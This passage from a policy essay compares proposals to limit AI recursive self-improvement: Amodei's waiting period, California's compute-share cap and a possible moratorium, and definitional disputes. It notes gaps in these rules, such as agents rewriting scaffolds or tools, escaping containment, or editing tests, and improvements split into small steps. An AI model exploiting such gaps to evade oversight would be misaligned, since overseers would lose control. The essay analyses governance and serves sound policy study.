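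The phrase "without human input" makes the definition very narrow. Of the eight test changes, it clearly covers only a new pretrained model, and only if an AI designed it alone. An engineer who chose one of three designs an AI proposed would have supplied human input, and arguably so would one who only pressed a button to start the run. The five changes outside the weights do not produce a successor in the ordinary sense. The wider demand for independent testing at every stage would be more likely to catch them, if the tests used the agent's real scaffold and tools.

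The recommendations aren't law. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to act on them quickly after taking office in January.

### Amodei's speed limit

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which developers would be barred from using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

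Anthropic has adopted a shorter version itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable (commitment quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

The rule restricts what a new model may work on, not which part of a system may change, and its effect depends on how much faster the new model makes the work. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build its next model with the help of its current one, and the new model would double the pace. If the company used the new model at once, it would finish in 60 days. With a 14-day wait, the old model does 14 days' work and the new one does the remaining 106 days' work in 53, so the company finishes in 67 days. If W is the wait and s is the speed-up, then:

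delay = W × (1 − 1/s)

| Wait | Delay if the new model doubles the pace | Delay if it multiplies the pace by ten | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7 days | 12.6 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 30 days | 54 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 45 days | 81 days | 4 |

The last column counts generations in a chain where each model helps to build its successor. A 90-day wait matters little while AI gives modest help, but if AI could do 120 days' work in 12, the wait would stretch those 12 days to 93. This is a strength because the limit tightens as self-improvement speeds up, and nobody has to measure the acceleration first.

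Fourteen days is too short to do much of this. Häggström, who thinks the companies should stop rather than slow down, supposes that it might take six more generations of Claude to reach the dangerous stage once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while six of the length Amodei recommends would add up to between 360 and 540 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. The company has also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, three times the length of the wait, and used the time partly to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

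The waiting period doesn't cover several kinds of change. The previous model may continue the research. A new model may rewrite its own scaffold or memory to do better on customers' work, because that isn't research on future models. The trigger also has no numerical threshold, so a company could avoid it by improving its models in small steps. The waiting period begins when training ends, so it has no start date for a continually trained model like Composer.

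Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also argues that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points, though he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. If Congress instead overrode state law on frontier models, SB 53 and the bills now before California's legislature could lose their force.

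### A cap on the share of compute

California state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December 2026, the day the legislative session opened. Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsors it, along with the advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project. The Information's *California Lawmakers to Unveil Pacing Bills; NSA May Restrict Cryptography Research* had described it as the main bill in favour of slowing AI development. Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* presents it as a safeguard against rapidly escalating capabilities.

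Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports its main provisions:

- The largest developers may devote only a limited share of their computing power to recursive self-improvement.
- They must wait before using a new model internally to train others.
- The Office of Emergency Services reviews both limits every quarter and can adjust them.
- Each month, developers publish how much computing power goes to safety and how much to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators verify the figures.

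Becker said the bill would apply to the five companies that are moving fastest, but did not name them. The size of the cap, the length of the wait and any legal definition of recursive self-improvement are not yet public. Focal News describes recursive self-improvement as AI systems building more capable successors. This is broader than Newsom's definition because it would still apply with a human involved, but narrower than the Beijing wording, which also covers successors of "similar" ability.

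A cap on the share of computing power used for self-improvement avoids having to approve each change. The company chooses its own experiments until it reaches the limit, and an evaluator needs only the records of its data centres. But the share depends on what the company counts as self-improvement. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing power in a month. An AI agent uses one of those units to design a better training method, and the company uses 30 to train a model with it. The share is 1% if only the agent's work counts, and 31% if the training run counts too. A 10% cap would forbid the project only if the training run counts.

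If a company's total computing power doubles, the amount that a fixed percentage allows also doubles. The quarterly review can correct for that, which is a good reason to leave the percentage out of the statute.

The cap would hardly limit self-improvement that needs little compute. The largest companies spend as much on computing in minutes as a whole run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost. But testing most ideas for better training takes large experiments, so a strict cap could slow progress toward new models even if it didn't limit changes to scaffolds and prompts at all.

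Descriptions of the California legislation differ. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports a package, introduced on the same day, that would establish a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and ensure emergency shutdown plans. This may be a separate proposal from the cap. A moratorium would need a much more exact definition of self-improvement than a cap would, because it would prohibit every change that met the definition.

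### Which test changes the proposals reach

The table covers a case in which one of the largest developers has just trained a new frontier model, and that model makes each change to the software-repairing agent by itself. The entries are based on the public descriptions, and many of them could change depending on a bill's final text.

| Test change | Khanna's bill | Newsom's recommendations | Amodei's speed limit | Becker and Bonta's bill |
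|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pretrained model | Banned without approval; training also needs a licence | Covered by the cap | The new model may not do this work during the wait | Covered by the cap and the wait |
| Reinforcement learning on an existing model | Probably needs a licence; may count as self-improvement | Covered if the result counts as a successor | Covered if the result counts as a future model | Covered if the result counts as a successor |
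| Fine-tuning on self-generated data | Same as for reinforcement learning | Same as for reinforcement learning | Same as for reinforcement learning | Same as for reinforcement learning |
| Scaffold rewrite | Banned if it changes containment or shutdown controls; otherwise unclear | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| New tool | Banned if it gets the agent past its containment; otherwise unclear | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
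| Saved memory | Unclear, but unlikely for one note | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Rewritten prompt | Banned if it changes core objectives; otherwise unclear | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| More inference compute | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Counts towards the cap only if the agent is building a successor |

Three of the four proposals are about AI systems that build other AI systems, so they mostly don't cover an agent that edits itself while repairing a company's software. This limit is defensible if the danger is runaway progress at a few laboratories, but it leaves such an agent free to become much better at breaking into computers by rewriting its tools.

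### Whether a definition is possible

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) objects that nobody can pause recursive self-improvement without first defining it. He distinguishes an AI that makes a limited improvement from one that improves the process for producing further improvements. He then asks which category covers ordinary work, such as a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that also runs the experiments and picks the best results. Without an enforceable answer, he isn't sure what a ban would prohibit. Lorica is openly wary of new regulation, but his objection doesn't depend on that.

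An AI's part in developing the next model can grow a little at a time. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to fix a slow step in the program that feeds data to a training run, and the run finishes 5% sooner. The next month, the agent tries 200 versions of the training method and the engineer picks the best. A month later, the agent picks the best version itself. Finally, the agent decides what to investigate, starts the training run and reports the result. All four stages make the next model better or cheaper.

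The definitions differ on which of these steps count. Ziosi and colleagues reserve the term for AI that fully automates AI research and development, which none of the four steps clearly does. Newsom's phrase covers at most the last step. The description of Becker's bill could cover all four, if an AI that speeds up a training run is helping to "build" the successor. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. Training a separate successor isn't self-improvement if the self is the model, but nearly everything the company's researchers do counts if the self is the company together with its models.

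A broad definition would cover much current work, since Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. Salvaggio cites an assessment that Anthropic commissioned from METR, which found that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously did in two. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. These figures can support either side of the debate over banning AI help with AI research. A ban would stop ordinary engineering, but that engineering is already producing some of the acceleration the ban is meant to prevent.

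If a law defined self-improvement by that acceleration instead of by the task, a court would have difficulty relying on a figure like METR's. METR had to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, and Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful, saying it might help competitors.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American research organisation, thinks it is worth distinguishing routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement. Krystal Jackson, who directs its AI security research, attempts this in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first piece in a series on the subject, and asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. That second question is more promising, because an inspector can examine a configuration. In the training example, an inspector could learn from the company's logs who started the run, who chose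 the winning method and whether the agent could edit the tests. The experiments on the Darwin Gödel Machine suggest also checking whether the agent produced in one round does the editing in the next.

None of these features gives a perfect boundary. Anthropic's ordinary work already has the last feature, because a new Claude model becomes the coding agent for the next one. A company could get around a rule based on who started the run by having an employee start it. Together, though, the features could sort most arrangements into milder and more serious ones, much as the nuclear criteria do without a number for "minimal".

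How precise the definition must be also depends on its legal consequences. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't tell people clearly what it forbids, so Khanna's penalties for deploying an unauthorised system would need precise terms. If the only consequence is a line in a monthly report, a broad and slightly vague definition does little harm. A two-week wait requires a level of precision between these two. Lorica regards short delays for safety tests as a reasonable compromise. He thinks it more practical to require an evaluation before an internal model helps to develop its successor, although he doubts that the laboratory's own assessment would be enough. He is less convinced by proposals to keep a model in public use for three to nine months first, because customers' use may reveal little about the risk of giving it a laboratory's research tools.

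### Regulating the developer

A legislature could avoid much of this by regulating companies instead of models or changes. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Their rules would cover the few large companies that develop the most powerful AI, identified by something like yearly spending on AI research and development. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to Ziosi and colleagues' list of advisers.

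Under such a law, a company on the list has to manage the risks of everything it does. This duty doesn't depend on a particular change, so it applies whether an agent became more capable through new weights, a new scaffold or a page of notes. A company can't avoid it by splitting an improvement into small releases or by keeping a training run just below 10^26 operations. The law also covers agents the company never releases, and dangers that have little to do with capability, such as poor protection against theft.

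Existing rules already focus partly on developers. SB 53 uses a model threshold to identify frontier developers, then gives the larger ones company-wide duties, including assessing internal use. Becker also lists five developers, and Khanna lists four. Spending is a better criterion than SB 53's revenue test, because a start-up with billions of dollars in funding and no sales can train a frontier model while staying below the $500 million revenue threshold.

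Under a general duty to manage risk, somebody at the company must still choose which of the day's many edits a senior person should see, and a regulator must be able to tell whether the choice was sensible. Evaluators inside the company are the most practical answer. Anthropic has begun to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's, and Amodei says that a White House accord on superintelligence encourages the rest of the industry to take similar steps. Evaluators with that access can ask about a new scaffold or a shared memory even though no statute mentions either. But they can only report what they see unless the law also gives them or the regulator the power to stop a change.

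The larger weakness is that much improvement happens outside the company that developed the model. A law on developers would not cover a customer who improves one of OpenAI's models with a prompt optimiser like GEPA, though OpenAI could at least monitor how customers use the model and close an account. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do even that. Anyone can download the small Qwen model for which Liu and colleagues evolved a much better scaffold. An American state can hardly supervise the model's developer, the Chinese company Alibaba, and Alibaba has no way to know about most of the copies.

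Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this because the greatest risks probably arise first among developers with the most money and the strongest models. That seems right for recursive self-improvement that needs large training runs. It is less reassuring for abilities that spread, because a scaffold that only a leading laboratory could write this year may be publicly available next year, along with model weights good enough to run it.
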